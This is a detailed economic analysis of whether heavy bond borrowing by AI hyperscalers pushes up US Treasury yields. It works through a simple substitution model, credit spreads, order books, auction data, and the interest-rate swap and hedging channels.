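b × (rise in corporate yield) − c × (rise in Treasury yield) = S

b × (rise in Treasury yield) − c × (rise in corporate yield) = 0

From the second line, the Treasury yield rises by c/b times as much as the corporate yield. Putting that into the first line gives the answers:

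rise in corporate yield = bS/(b² − c²)

rise in Treasury yield = cS/(b² − c²)

rise in credit spread = S/(b + c)

If b = 100, c = 80 and S = 36, then b² − c² is 3,600. The corporate yield rises by 1.0 basis point and the Treasury yield by 0.8, even though the government hasn't borrowed any more, so the spread widens by 0.2. These numbers are only illustrative. Economists have measured the real slopes from past changes in the supply of bonds.

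If investors are less willing to switch and c is only 20, the same sale raises the corporate yield by 0.375 basis points and the Treasury yield by 0.075. Most of the rise in the corporate yield now comes from a wider spread over Treasuries. A third case is a much deeper market, in which investors respond ten times as strongly to yields.

| b | c | Rise in corporate yield | Rise in Treasury yield | Rise in spread |
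|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.375 | 0.075 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.0375 | 0.0075 | 0.03 |

Yardeni infers from narrow spreads that corporate borrowing has pushed up Treasury yields instead of spreads. The table shows why this inference is weak. Lowering c from 80 to 20 removes more than nine-tenths of the effect on Treasuries, but increases the rise in the spread only from 0.2 to 0.3. Even if c were zero, the spread would rise by just 0.36. Credit spreads move for so many other reasons that an observer could not use them to tell these cases apart. The spread is steadiest in the deep market, where corporate supply has almost no effect on any yields. A steady spread is therefore consistent with close substitution, but also with no supply effect at all.

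The model also conflicts slightly with the strong version of Yardeni's argument, in which the Treasury yield moves and the spread doesn't change. In the model, extra corporate supply always widens the spread a little, because investors need some incentive to hold more corporate bonds alongside the same number of Treasuries. If spreads didn't move during a borrowing boom, either something else was narrowing them or supply had little effect.

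### Whether spreads stayed narrow

Yardeni is right about spreads for investment-grade companies as a whole. The Wealth Advisor reported an average spread of 86 basis points in May 2026, slightly wider than in previous weeks but still near historic lows. Later in the year, when issuance was above $1.5 trillion, BNY found spreads close to their narrowest since Covid.

The hyperscalers' own spreads did widen. The Irish Times' *Investor angst over Big Tech's AI spending spills into bond market* (2025) cited Bank of America data in which the spread on a basket of their bonds rose from 50 basis points in September 2025 to 78 in November. TwentyFour puts the widening during 2026 at around 30 basis points. CTV News points out that this is a big change for a sector that used to have some of the tightest spreads in the corporate market.

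Both observations can be true because the hyperscalers make up only about 4.5% of a widely used index of US corporate bonds, by TwentyFour's count. If spreads on their bonds widen by 30 basis points, the index's average spread rises by little more than 1 basis point. An index average is therefore a poor measure of how AI borrowing affects spreads.

For each company, PIMCO subtracted the spread on a ten-year bond from the spread on a thirty-year one, which shows how much extra spread investors want for lending to the same company for longer. By late May this difference had grown for the hyperscalers but not for other non-financial companies. The hyperscalers had sold a disproportionate amount of thirty-year debt, so PIMCO concluded that investors were asking for a higher spread where supply was heaviest.

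PIMCO reported in an autumn commentary on Advisor Perspectives that AI-related borrowers had accounted for nearly a quarter of the year's dollar bonds from non-financial companies, yet spreads for other companies hadn't widened meaningfully. PIMCO thinks the market is absorbing the supply shock "at its source", in the bonds of the companies that caused it.

This is fairly strong evidence that AI bonds don't push up Treasury yields much by competing with Treasuries directly. A bond from another large company should be a closer substitute for a Meta bond than a Treasury is. If investors were giving up other bonds to buy Meta's, they should have given up other companies' bonds first, and the spreads of those bonds over Treasuries should have widened. The evidence isn't conclusive, because some investors may treat very safe technology bonds as closer to Treasuries than to a carmaker's debt. But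 in that case the hyperscalers' own spreads should have stayed narrow, and they widened.

Hyperscaler spreads could also have widened because investors worried about default, in which case the widening is little evidence of a supply effect. S&P Global's July warning, which Ma quotes, was partly about investors "growing leery of quickly rising leverage" at companies known for reliable cash flow. Comparing bonds that the same company has sold in different currencies can help separate the two explanations. Alphabet is equally likely to default on its euro bonds and its dollar bonds, so a difference in how they trade must come from something else. PIMCO's Lotfi Karoui, in *The AI Split Between U.S. Dollar and Euro Investment Grade*, calls this a cleaner test of supply. According to the summary on Advisor Perspectives, the hyperscalers' euro bonds were less volatile than their dollar bonds, which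 he attributes to heavier supply and more investor fatigue in dollars. Supply therefore seems to explain at least some of the widening in dollar spreads.

In the model, each basis point of spread widening comes with a rise of c/(b − c) basis points in the Treasury yield, which is four basis points when c is 80 and a quarter of one when c is 20. If supply had caused all 30 basis points of the hyperscalers' widening, the model would imply a rise in Treasury yields of 120 basis points under close substitution (c = 80) and about 7.5 under loose substitution (c = 20). TwentyFour puts the actual rise in the thirty-year yield since the start of the year at roughly 40 basis points, from all causes together. The model is crude, and so is this use of it, since part of the widening was surely about credit risk. But the comparison suggests that hyperscaler bonds and Treasuries are not very close substitutes,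 or that supply explains only a small part of the wider spreads.

### Tight against what?

Whether spreads are narrow also depends on the benchmark. Investors sometimes compare corporate bond yields with the fixed rate on interest-rate swaps instead of with Treasury yields. In a swap, one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays a floating one. Ten-year swap rates have been below the ten-year Treasury yield for years, so a ten-year corporate bond's spread is wider when measured against swaps.

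Suppose the swap rate is 4.35%, the Treasury yields 4.75% and a company's bond yields 5.55%. The bond's spread is 80 basis points over the Treasury but 120 over the swap rate. If investors then become more worried about the federal deficit and only the Treasury yield rises, to 4.95%, the spread over the Treasury shrinks to 60 basis points. The company's bond looks more expensive relative to the Treasury, although its price hasn't changed.

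In *Rich Spreads, Cheap Treasuries, and an Incomplete Explanation*, Karoui concludes that cheap Treasuries affect the measured level of credit spreads but explain little of how they move. US corporate bonds look somewhat less expensive by historical standards when measured against swaps rather than Treasuries. But he found almost no relationship between monthly changes in swap spreads and monthly changes in credit spreads, leaving out the first months of the pandemic.

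This supports Yardeni's argument a little, since it means steady spreads are probably not just a quirk of measurement. It also supports the rival explanation that the deficit raised Treasury yields and corporate yields followed. If credit spreads don't shrink when Treasuries become cheaper relative to swaps, corporate yields must be rising along with Treasury yields.

BNY also attributes narrow corporate spreads to high Treasury yields. Many corporate bond buyers, especially insurers, care more about the total yield than the spread. When Treasury yields are high, a corporate bond pays well even with a thin spread, so these buyers keep buying and the spread stays thin. BNY calls this partly circular, because strong demand lets hyperscalers sell more long bonds, which in its view pushes long yields slightly higher. But the deficit or inflation can start this process, and BNY thinks those are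 the main reasons for higher yields.

### What the hyperscalers had to offer buyers

Spreads on a company's existing bonds reflect what investors think of its debt in general. To sell several billion dollars of new bonds in a day, the company usually has to offer a slightly higher yield than its existing bonds offer. This extra yield is called the new-issue concession.

The concession on long hyperscaler bonds rose over the summer, according to BNY, from 5 basis points for Nvidia's sale in mid-June to more than 20 for Amazon's in early July and Alphabet's in early August, the highest of the year for such bonds. George Catrambone of the fund manager DWS, quoted by CTV News, also said investors were starting to demand larger concessions as volumes reached records.

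The companies pay these concessions themselves. On $5 billion of thirty-year bonds, a concession of 20 basis points costs $10 million a year. That is almost nothing to Amazon, which helps explain why the extra cost hasn't stopped the borrowing. But the concessions don't fit well with the claim that investors were so eager to buy the bonds that only Treasury yields had to adjust.

Orders for Amazon's July sale were also weak, but published figures range from 1.4 to 2.5 times the bonds on offer because the order book changes during the day. The banks running a sale first suggest a generous yield and collect orders. If orders are plentiful, the banks lower the yield, and investors who find it too low withdraw, leaving the final order book smaller than its peak.

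According to GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading*, orders for Amazon's $25 billion bond sale peaked at $62 billion, or about 2.5 times its size. After the banks tightened the terms, orders fell to almost $41 billion, or 1.6 times. Amazon's dollar sale in March had finished with about $119 billion of orders for $37 billion of bonds, or 3.2 times.

| Figure for Amazon's July sale | Orders ÷ bonds sold |
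|---|---|
| Peak orders, whole sale (GlobalCapital) | 2.5 |
| Final orders, whole sale (GlobalCapital) | 1.6 |
| Thirty-year bonds (TwentyFour) | 2.5 |
| Weakest of the long maturities (BNY) | 1.4 |

TwentyFour's figure for the thirty-year bonds probably measures peak orders, because the final order book for the whole sale was much smaller and BNY's figure for long maturities is smaller still. The right comparison is between final order books, and on that basis demand relative to supply halved between March and July.

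A single sale is limited evidence, though. BNY says Amazon's came while the hedge fund Situational Awareness was unwinding its positions and after SpaceX's spread had widened by nearly 100 basis points, and that Amazon surprised the market by selling more than expected. (BNY gives the date as both early June and early July. July is right.) Other sales went well. TwentyFour counts orders of 3.6 times the amount on offer for Meta's thirty-year bonds, 4.5 times for Oracle's and 4.6 times for Alphabet's in August, against an average of 2.98 times across the US investment-grade market this year.

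Alphabet's sale had both a big concession and a big order book. Investors still had plenty of money for thirty-year technology bonds in August, but they wanted a higher yield to buy them. The size of an order book is a poor measure of demand without the price, and BNY admits that its chart of order books would show a different pattern if the companies had sold their bonds in a different sequence.

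Some of the investors GlobalCapital quotes had stopped rushing to buy at each new bond sale because they expected another one soon, possibly on better terms. They were comparing the Amazon bond with the next hyperscaler bond, not with Treasuries.

Borrowing abroad may be another sign that the dollar market is running short of buyers. BNY notes that Alphabet accepted a yield of 6.98% on a twenty-year Australian dollar bond, the highest yield it has ever paid. But a foreign sale doesn't always mean a company has run out of buyers at home. TwentyFour thinks Alphabet sold its hundred-year bond in London because British investors are among the few who regularly buy bonds that long. Alphabet sold £1 billion of the bond and received orders for £9.5 billion.

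### Why wider spreads may weaken the effect

MSCI's argument of early September starts from the same widening in spreads. When a hyperscaler has excellent credit and its bond yields barely more than a Treasury, an investor might hold either. As the bond's spread moves towards that of an ordinary investment-grade company, investors buy it for the credit spread and worry about the credit risk. MSCI therefore expects it to compete less directly with Treasuries. In the model this is a fall in c, and lowering c from 80 to 20 cut the effect on the Treasury yield from 0.8 to 0.075.

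MSCI measured spreads over swaps rather than Treasuries, so its finding doesn't depend on how cheap Treasuries are. But it used five-year bonds, and the argument about crowding out is mostly about much longer ones.

But a wider spread also means the corporate bond yields more relative to a Treasury, which should draw more investors out of Treasuries. Both effects are real, but they apply to different investors. An insurer with room for more credit risk may well buy when the spread goes from 80 to 110 basis points, while a foreign reserve manager who wanted something almost as safe as a Treasury may stop considering the bond. Whether c falls depends on which kind of investor is more common among the buyers, and MSCI's spread data don't show that.

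Events in the autumn made AI bonds look less like Treasuries. 杨, in *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*, relayed a Bloomberg report that bonds for an Oracle data centre in Michigan had fallen from 98.7 cents on the dollar at issue to about 88. The cost of insuring Meta's debt against default reached a record. PIMCO observed on Advisor Perspectives that Treasury yields fell during one bout of trouble in technology shares because investors wanted safety. Investors who buy Treasuries when they are nervous about AI evidently don't regard AI bonds as interchangeable with them.

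Some of the pressure on AI debt has since eased. In late September, investment-grade bonds that depend on data centres leased to hyperscalers yielded close to 180 basis points more than the hyperscalers' own bonds. By 10 November the gap was about 146, according to PIMCO figures reported in 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026). PIMCO expects the gap to narrow further because permit problems and higher costs are delaying construction, and therefore new bond sales. By MSCI's logic, narrower spreads would make AI bonds closer substitutes for Treasuries again, but there would also be fewer AI bonds.

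MSCI says that enough hyperscaler debt could push up yields on every kind of bond, including Treasuries, even without direct competition between them. This is because investors, in principle, spread their money across all bonds according to what each pays for its risk. Many rules and habits interfere with this, but MSCI still expects the supply of debt on this scale to have some effect.

### The objection that there is no fixed pool of money

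Yardeni's line about capital flowing into corporate bonds and not into Treasuries suggests that companies and the government draw on a fixed pool of money. ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, an economics newsletter, objects that no such pool exists. Banks create new deposits when they make loans, so a company that wants a data centre doesn't have to find existing savings first. The objection is correct about money, since whatever Meta borrows ends up with its suppliers and their workers, who can buy Treasuries with it.

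The two-bond model doesn't need a fixed pool either, and would break down with one. If the pool were fixed, every dollar that a higher corporate yield attracted would have to come out of Treasuries, so c would equal b and the formulas would divide by zero. No yield would be high enough to attract buyers for the extra bonds. With b = 100 and c = 80, both yields rise until they have attracted the whole $36 billion from outside the bond market.

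However, a bond sale leaves investors with more long-term interest-rate risk. ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS accepts that investors may be willing to carry only a limited amount of this risk, and calls that "a completely different proposition" from a shortage of savings. It describes this as an effect on investors' portfolios, and thinks it is far too small to explain the main rise in Treasury yields.

BNY points to more than $8 trillion in dollar money-market funds as a possible source of demand for bonds, so there is clearly no shortage of cash. But people hold these funds because their value hardly moves, and they will want a higher yield to take on the risk of a thirty-year bond. The crowding-out argument is therefore more plausible, and more modest, as a claim that investors need higher yields to hold more long-term debt than as a claim that cash is short. According to Newsroom America, AMRO interprets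 the higher term premium in Treasuries as compensation for absorbing more long-dated corporate debt.

Srini Ramaswamy, the Dallas economist, told BNN Bloomberg (2026) that many institutions have internal limits on how much they may lend to any one company and on how much duration they may hold. The duration limit can reduce demand for Treasuries, because a pension fund that has reached it can buy a long Amazon bond only by selling another long bond, which may be a Treasury. The single-company limit widens Amazon's spread instead, because a fund that has reached its limit for Amazon can't buy the bond at any yield and Amazon has to find another buyer. As the hyperscalers keep issuing bonds, more investors should reach the single-company limit, which is another reason to expect Amazon rather than the government to bear the cost.

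Institutions also limit how much credit risk they take. Yulia Alekseeva of MissionSquare told Axios not to expect a "full rotation" out of Treasuries, because the corporate bond market isn't deep enough.

In May, PIMCO doubted that the market had reached the limit of the duration it can bear, because the average duration of two major bond indexes was still well below its post-Covid peak. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because duration falls automatically when yields rise. Yields were very low in the years just after Covid, so the average would be lower now even if companies had sold exactly the same mix of bonds. The average also leaves out how much the market has grown. An investor with twice as many bonds of slightly shorter duration has more interest-rate risk than before.

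In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) divided the US economy into households, financial firms, other companies and the government, and looked at which of them save more than they invest. In the technology boom around 2000, non-financial companies went from net saving to net borrowing, and for a few years their borrowing accounted for the entire current account deficit. In the first quarter of 2026, these companies were still net savers, and the government was absorbing the savings of everyone else.

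This is a serious problem for the claim that AI companies are draining the nation's savings, but it matters less for the narrower claim about long-term risk. Suppose Oracle sells $10 billion of thirty-year bonds while other companies put $10 billion of profits into three-month bills. The corporate sector has borrowed nothing on balance, but investors now hold $10 billion more in long bonds and $10 billion less in bills. Sector balances don't show this shift. Brooks's data also end in March, before the large bond sales of the summer.

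### Demand at Treasury auctions

If investors are turning from Treasuries to corporate bonds, Treasury auctions should attract weaker demand. Analysts gauge that demand partly by the bid-to-cover ratio, which is the value of the bids divided by the value of the bonds on sale. They also compare the auction yield with the yield at which dealers were trading the new bond just before the bidding deadline. If the auction yield is higher, the auction has a "tail", meaning that the Treasury had to pay more than traders expected, and if it is lower, demand was stronger than expected.

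BNY reports that thirty-year auctions beat expectations early in 2026 but have had tails since April. The average bid-to-cover ratio for twenty- and thirty-year bonds also drifted down during the year. Both changes are in the direction crowding out predicts.

They are also small. BNY itself says that the ratios are still within their historical range and show no broad loss of appetite for Treasuries. It treats auction cover and corporate order books as rough indicators of direction whose numbers are not directly comparable. The Swiss bank Julius Baer, cited by Pound Sterling Live, found that auctions were still clearing smoothly, though buyers had become more sensitive to price.

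The timing isn't clear evidence against the hyperscalers either. Tails began in April, shortly after Amazon's record sale in March, but also shortly after the war with Iran had led investors to expect tighter policy from the Federal Reserve. Investors who are unsure where interest rates are going will bid cautiously for thirty-year bonds even if Amazon isn't borrowing.

A tail also measures only how far demand fell short of what traders expected. If they expect weak bidding because a big corporate bond sale is coming, they will sell the new Treasury beforehand and its yield will rise before the auction. The auction may then have no tail. For the same reason, a run of tails doesn't mean that yields rose by the sum of the tails.

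### Who bought the bonds

The most direct evidence for crowding out would be a list of investors who sold Treasuries to buy AI bonds, but no such list exists. The available data cover only what various groups bought and sold, and it is hard to infer cause from them.

The main difficulty, which follows from the model, is that crowding out appears only in the price of Treasuries, not in the total amount investors hold. Every bond has an owner, so if companies sell more bonds, investors as a group will hold more corporate bonds. If the government keeps selling Treasuries, they will hold more of those too, whether yields rise by a lot or not at all. In the example with b = 100 and c = 80, Treasury yields rose because investors wanted fewer Treasuries, but investors as a group held just as many after the rise as before, since any Treasuries that some of them sold were bought by others.

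Yardeni's figures for private foreign investors are $390 billion of corporate bonds and $329 billion of Treasury notes and bonds. To show that these investors' preferences had shifted, one would need to compare that split with earlier years and account for companies having sold far more bonds.

Most of the $390 billion that foreigners spent probably didn't go to AI companies. If hyperscaler bonds made up 11% of their purchases, matching those bonds' share of investment-grade supply, foreigners bought about $43 billion of them, roughly an eighth of what they put into Treasuries. They may have favored technology bonds, but the preference would have to be very strong for AI debt to make up most of their purchases.

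Axios also says that foreign central banks and finance ministries have become less willing to buy Treasuries, which leaves hedge funds with more of the market. Yields may well rise if a foreign central bank stops buying Treasuries, but a bank that stops because it is worried about sanctions or needs dollars to support its currency isn't doing so to buy Meta's bonds.

BNY's data on foreign investors show a slight change in the opposite direction. BNY holds securities in custody for large investors around the world, and it found that foreign holdings of US investment-grade bonds had fallen by just over $1 billion in 2026. This doesn't refute Yardeni, because BNY's data cover only its own clients and Yardeni used Treasury and LSEG data for a different twelve months. But the discrepancy is a reason for caution about using either source to measure foreign appetite for AI debt.

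The custody data are more useful for comparing types of investor. BNY clients' holdings of long Treasuries were above their twelve-month level at the start of the year and fell mostly from mid-June, as hyperscaler bond sales were growing. They recovered somewhat in late summer because American investors bought more. From late June, the thirty-year Treasury yield and the spread on thirty-year hyperscaler bonds rose together. BNY interprets this as a sign that investors wanted higher returns for holding any long bond. This fits the model better than Yardeni's account, in which the spread hardly moves.

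| BNY's clients | Long Treasuries in 2026 | Investment-grade corporate bonds in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pension funds, endowments and other asset owners | Down | Not up |
| Banks and broker-dealers | Down 12% | Up 9% |
| Non-financial and other corporate clients | Down | Up $3 billion |
| Investment managers | Up more than 50%, from a smaller base | Up $12 billion |

Insurers also added $18 billion of investment-grade bonds. Overall, BNY sees a marginal shift from Treasuries into corporate bonds but no broad cause for alarm, since other investors are still buying Treasuries.

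The case for a rotation is weaker when each investor group is considered separately. Pension funds and endowments, one of the two largest groups of long-term Treasury holders in the data, cut their Treasuries without adding to their investment-grade corporate bonds. Baird-Remba (2026), in *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?*, reports that pension funds and insurers are turning to the technology giants' debt. For pension funds, this is consistent with BNY's data only if they also sold other companies' bonds, in which case much of the competition was between companies. Investment managers bought more Treasuries and more corporate bonds.

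Only banks and corporate clients bought corporate bonds while selling Treasuries, the pattern expected from the direct route. Even for them, the data don't show which decision came first. If a treasurer sold long Treasuries in June for fear of inflation and bought Alphabet's bonds in August because yields had become attractive, the figures would look the same as if the treasurer had sold the Treasuries to buy AI debt.

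Price movements around individual bond sales are better evidence of cause, but researchers disagree about those too. AMRO found that Treasury yields rose more on days when hyperscalers announced bond sales, while PIMCO found almost no evidence of direct crowding out, according to 钛媒体's *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应*.

Banks may be hedging rather than substituting corporate bonds for Treasuries, even though they look like the clearest case of substitution. BNY points out that banks and dealers who take on corporate bonds often sell Treasuries of the same maturity to cancel out the interest-rate risk. A bank that does this with Amazon's bonds wants to earn Amazon's credit spread without betting on interest rates. Its sale still pushes down the price of Treasuries.

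## How swaps and hedging pass AI borrowing on to the Treasury market

AI borrowing can raise Treasury yields even if no pension fund gives up Treasuries to buy corporate bonds. This can happen, for example, when banks sell Treasuries to hedge corporate bonds. Some of the other routes don't involve corporate bonds at all.

### A floating-rate loan that becomes a fixed-rate one

The separate companies that build data centres for hyperscalers are often joint ventures, which raise equity from several sponsors and borrow the rest privately, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Private lenders typically prefer floating-rate loans, while the owner of a data centre usually wants fixed payments. An interest-rate swap lets the lender receive a floating rate while the owner in effect pays a fixed one.

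Suppose such a company borrows $1 billion for ten years at 2.5 percentage points above SOFR, the rate on overnight loans secured by Treasuries. It then agrees with a swap dealer, usually a large bank, to pay 4.35% a year on $1 billion and receive SOFR on the same amount.

| SOFR | Interest on the loan | Swap | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | $43.0 million | Company pays $25.5 million | $68.5 million |
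| 3.8% | $63.0 million | Company pays $5.5 million | $68.5 million |
| 5.8% | $83.0 million | Company receives $14.5 million | $68.5 million |

The company pays 6.85% whatever happens to SOFR, as if it had sold a fixed-rate bond. The lender has a loan whose value hardly changes when rates move. The dealer has the interest-rate risk, because it has agreed to receive a fixed 4.35% for ten years. If the ten-year swap rate rises by one basis point, the dealer's contract loses about $800,000, which is roughly what an investor would lose on $1 billion of ten-year Treasury notes. The loan has therefore added about $1 billion of ten-year equivalents to the market without anyone selling a bond.

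Dealers don't want to keep this risk. According to *Demand–Supply Imbalance Risk and Long-Term Swap Spreads* (Hanson, Malkhozov and Venter, 2022), most of their customers, including pension funds and insurers, have wanted to receive a fixed rate since the 2008 financial crisis. Dealers pay them the fixed rate and own Treasuries as a hedge. A data-centre company wants to pay a fixed rate, so the dealer can match it with a pension fund and sell about $1 billion of Treasuries it no longer needs. Some other investor has to buy those Treasuries, and will probably want a higher yield.

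De Vere and colleagues call this "synthetic" supply. Based on anecdotes from people in the market, they put it at perhaps $50 billion or more of ten-year equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025. The Treasury sold $540 billion of ten-year notes in a year, according to BNN Bloomberg, or about $45 billion a month, so the swaps would be like adding a monthly auction every quarter. Ramaswamy said in June that the figure was probably higher by then. Even at a steady $50 billion a quarter, swaps would raise AI borrowing from about an eighth to nearly a fifth of the interest-rate risk the Treasury supplies.

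An anecdote is weak evidence for this. Adding up private loans wouldn't give a much better estimate, because the amount of interest-rate risk each borrower supplies depends on how long the swap lasts. A borrower who fixes the rate on a construction loan for five years supplies little more than half as much risk as one who fixes it for ten, and a borrower who leaves the rate floating supplies almost none.

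Ramaswamy also thinks investors' internal limits on duration lead companies to use more swaps. A fund that has reached its limit can still buy a technology company's three-year bond or lend to it at a floating rate. The company can then use a swap to fix its interest rate for much longer. The fund stays within its limit, but the swap still passes long-term interest-rate risk to the market.

### When a technology company borrows instead of a bank

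Suppose a bank sells $1 billion of ten-year bonds at a fixed rate. Banks tend to prefer floating-rate debt, so the bank agrees with a dealer to receive a fixed rate and pay SOFR. The dealer then needs someone to pay it a fixed rate. De Vere and colleagues point to investors who have bought Treasuries with borrowed money, such as hedge funds. Such a fund wants to earn the small difference between the Treasury yield and the swap rate without betting on interest rates, so it is willing to pay fixed.

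The fixed payments now run from the government to the hedge fund, the dealer, the bank, and then the bank's bondholders. Only those bondholders bear any long-term interest-rate risk. There are $2 billion of fixed-rate securities in the market, but investors bear the interest-rate risk of only $1 billion.

If Meta sells the $1 billion of bonds instead and keeps its fixed rate, nobody takes the risk off the hedge fund's hands.

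| | Bank sells the bonds | Meta sells the bonds |
|---|---|---|
| New ten-year corporate bonds | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Ten-year Treasuries | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Risk the issuer takes back through a swap | $1 billion | None |
| Risk left for investors | $1 billion | $2 billion |

Total borrowing is the same in both columns, but investors bear twice as much risk in the second. MSCI makes the same argument and adds that utilities also keep their fixed rates, so a boom in power-company bonds would have a similar effect.

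This matters only if banks sell fewer bonds because the hyperscalers are selling more. De Vere and colleagues describe that only as "conceivable", and it doesn't seem to have happened by the summer. Financial firms sold 46% of all US corporate bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026, when total sales were 41% higher than a year earlier. Their sales could have fallen only if their share a year earlier had been above about 65%. That is hard to believe, since the Dallas economists put financial firms' share of investment-grade bonds at about 38% for 2025. Banks might have sold even more without the competition, but nobody can observe that.

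Issuance of thirty-year bonds has shifted toward AI companies, and PIMCO found that other companies' issuance was unusually low. But if a thirty-year bond from Meta replaces one that a railway would have sold and kept at a fixed rate, the amount of interest-rate risk does not change.

The argument also assumes that technology companies don't swap their bonds to floating rates, but they might. Hanson and colleagues report that American non-financial companies typically do, and cite earlier research that they do it more when long-term rates are well above short-term ones, as they were in August 2026. British companies do the opposite and consistently pay fixed, according to *The Market for Sharing Interest Rate Risk* (Khetan, Li and colleagues, 2025), which used Bank of England records of nearly every interest-rate swap in the country. The Dallas economists argue sensibly that data-centre owners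 want fixed rates, but this is a prediction about what the companies prefer, and the economists give no count of the swaps. A hyperscaler finance chief who agreed with Scott Bessent that rates were going to fall could sell thirty-year bonds and swap half of them to floating. The usual conversion to ten-year equivalents would then overstate the company's effect on the market.

### Hedging around a bond sale

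A company that plans to sell bonds next month doesn't know what the Treasury yield will be then. It can fix that yield in advance with a Treasury lock, which is a contract with a bank. The bank pays the company if the yield rises before the sale, and the company pays the bank if the yield falls.

Suppose Amazon plans to sell $5 billion of ten-year bonds and hedges half of them with a bank. *Corporate hedging to save debt costs may have worsened 10yr sell-off* (Ramakrishnan and Barbuscia, 2025) quotes an adviser who says that is about the usual proportion. If the ten-year yield rises by 10 basis points before the sale, Amazon will pay an extra $5 million a year in interest for ten years. But the bank pays Amazon about $19.5 million straight away, roughly half of what the extra interest is worth today.

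The bank protects itself by shorting $2.5 billion of ten-year notes, which means borrowing and selling them. This puts downward pressure on Treasury prices before Amazon has sold any bonds. When Amazon prices its bonds, the contract ends and the bank buys the notes back.

Ramakrishnan and Barbuscia thought they could see hedging push up Treasury yields in January 2025, when companies planned to sell nearly $190 billion of bonds. The ten-year yield rose from 4.38% on 17 December to 4.8% on 13 January, and dealers' net short positions in ten-year Treasury futures reached a record. If every company had hedged half its sale, banks would have shorted about $95 billion of Treasuries, almost as much as the government auctioned in the first eight days of the year. But their evidence is mostly the timing, and yields had been rising since September as investors reconsidered growth, inflation and Donald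 Trump's policies. Companies disclose these hedges only later, so the journalists accept that nobody could know how large they were.

Treasury locks can last from a few hours to several years. *Volatile rates spark corporate interest in pre-issuance hedging*, from NeuGroup, a network of corporate treasurers, says companies mainly use them for bond sales three to six months away. For longer periods they prefer forward-starting swaps, in which the company agrees today to pay a fixed rate from a later date. The data company S&P Global took out a hedge for an acquisition it agreed in 2020. Its finance chief told Bloomberg, in an article on Advisor Perspectives (2024), that the hedge cut 75 basis points off the cost of a $750 million bond in 2023 and that some of it was left for a refinancing in 2025.

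A lock of any length only brings forward the date when the market has to absorb the interest-rate risk. When the company sells its bonds, the buyers take on that risk and the hedge ends. If hyperscalers sell bonds at a steady pace, new locks replace old ones, and the total outstanding stays about the same. A steady total could keep Treasury yields slightly higher than they would otherwise be, but it couldn't keep pushing them up.

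Once the bonds are on sale, banks and some investors also hedge. If the banks running the sale are left with some of the bonds, they short Treasuries until they find buyers, usually within days. Some investors want only the credit spread. A hedge fund might buy Amazon's thirty-year bond, short a thirty-year Treasury and hold both positions as long as the spread looks attractive.

TwentyFour Asset Management calls this a second round of selling, on top of the demand that the Amazon bond takes from Treasuries. The selling is real, but it doesn't add to the total risk that investors have to bear. If Amazon sells $5 billion of thirty-year bonds and hedge funds buy $1 billion of them, the funds short about $1 billion of Treasuries. Whoever buys those Treasuries takes on the risk that the hedge funds didn't want, so investors together still bear $5 billion of new thirty-year risk, the same as if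 insurers had bought the whole sale. Hedging does change which bonds come under pressure. An insurer that has bought Amazon's bond might sell a railway bond to make room for it, but a hedge fund shorts Treasuries.

| Trade | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|
| Underwriter shorts Treasuries against unsold bonds | Hours or days |
| Bank shorts Treasuries against a Treasury lock | Hours to about six months |
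| Company pays fixed on a forward-starting swap | Months, sometimes two years or more |
| Buyer shorts Treasuries to keep only the credit spread | As long as it wants the position |
| Data-centre owner swaps a floating-rate loan to fixed | Up to the life of the loan |
| Technology company replaces a bank that would have swapped | The life of the bond |

The short-lived trades could explain a week of rising Treasury yields around a big bond sale, but a rise that lasts from spring to autumn would have to come from the entries in the lower half of the table or from the bonds themselves.

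### The Dallas Fed's test

Nobody publishes a tally of data-centre swaps, so De Vere and colleagues looked for signs of them in market prices. They reasoned that extra government debt and extra swapped corporate debt should affect one price in the same way and another in opposite ways.

They agree on one price, the slope of the yield curve, measured here as the thirty-year Treasury yield minus the ten-year yield. More long-term debt of either kind should make the curve steeper, because investors want more compensation for holding it.

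The other price is the thirty-year Treasury yield minus the thirty-year swap rate, which is the usual swap spread with the sign reversed. If the Treasury yields 5.2% and the swap rate is 4.4%, this gap is +80 basis points and the swap spread is −80. A wider gap means that Treasuries have become cheaper relative to swaps.

When the government sells more long bonds, Treasury yields should rise by more than swap rates, so the gap between them widens. When data-centre owners pay fixed on more swaps, they push up swap rates first. Dealers then sell the Treasuries they no longer need, which pushes up Treasury yields too. Treasury yields should rise by less than swap rates in this case, so the gap narrows.

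| | Slope of the yield curve | Treasury yield minus swap rate |
|---|---|---|
| More long-term government debt | Steeper | Wider |
| More AI debt swapped to fixed | Steeper | Narrower |

The effect in the first row seems to occur in practice. In February 2026 some investors hoped the Treasury would hint at smaller auctions. It didn't, and MNI (2026), a financial news service, reported that the curve steepened slightly and swap spreads "tightened", which to traders means that Treasuries got cheaper relative to swaps.

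The slope and the gap both move for many reasons, so the economists didn't simply check whether one had risen and the other had fallen. They measured how strongly each responds to the ten-year term premium, which should rise with the supply of long-term debt whatever its source. Suppose that a 10-basis-point rise in the premium used to come with a rise of 3 basis points in the slope and 4 in the gap. If the figures are now 5 and 2, the slope has become more sensitive and the gap less so, which is the divergence that swapped AI debt should produce. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

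Because estimates of the term premium differ so much, the test used three common ones, from models by Adrian, Crump and Moench; Kim and Wright; and Christensen, Diebold and Rudebusch. The slope had become more sensitive to all three. The gap had become less sensitive to two of them, as predicted, but modestly more sensitive to the third.

The misfit is a problem, and the agreement between the other two versions is only limited reassurance, because all three use the same slope and the same gap over the same months. They are closer to one test measured three ways than to three separate tests. The result for the slope is also weaker than it looks, because economists estimate the term premium largely from Treasury yields, which builds in some connection between the premium and the slope.

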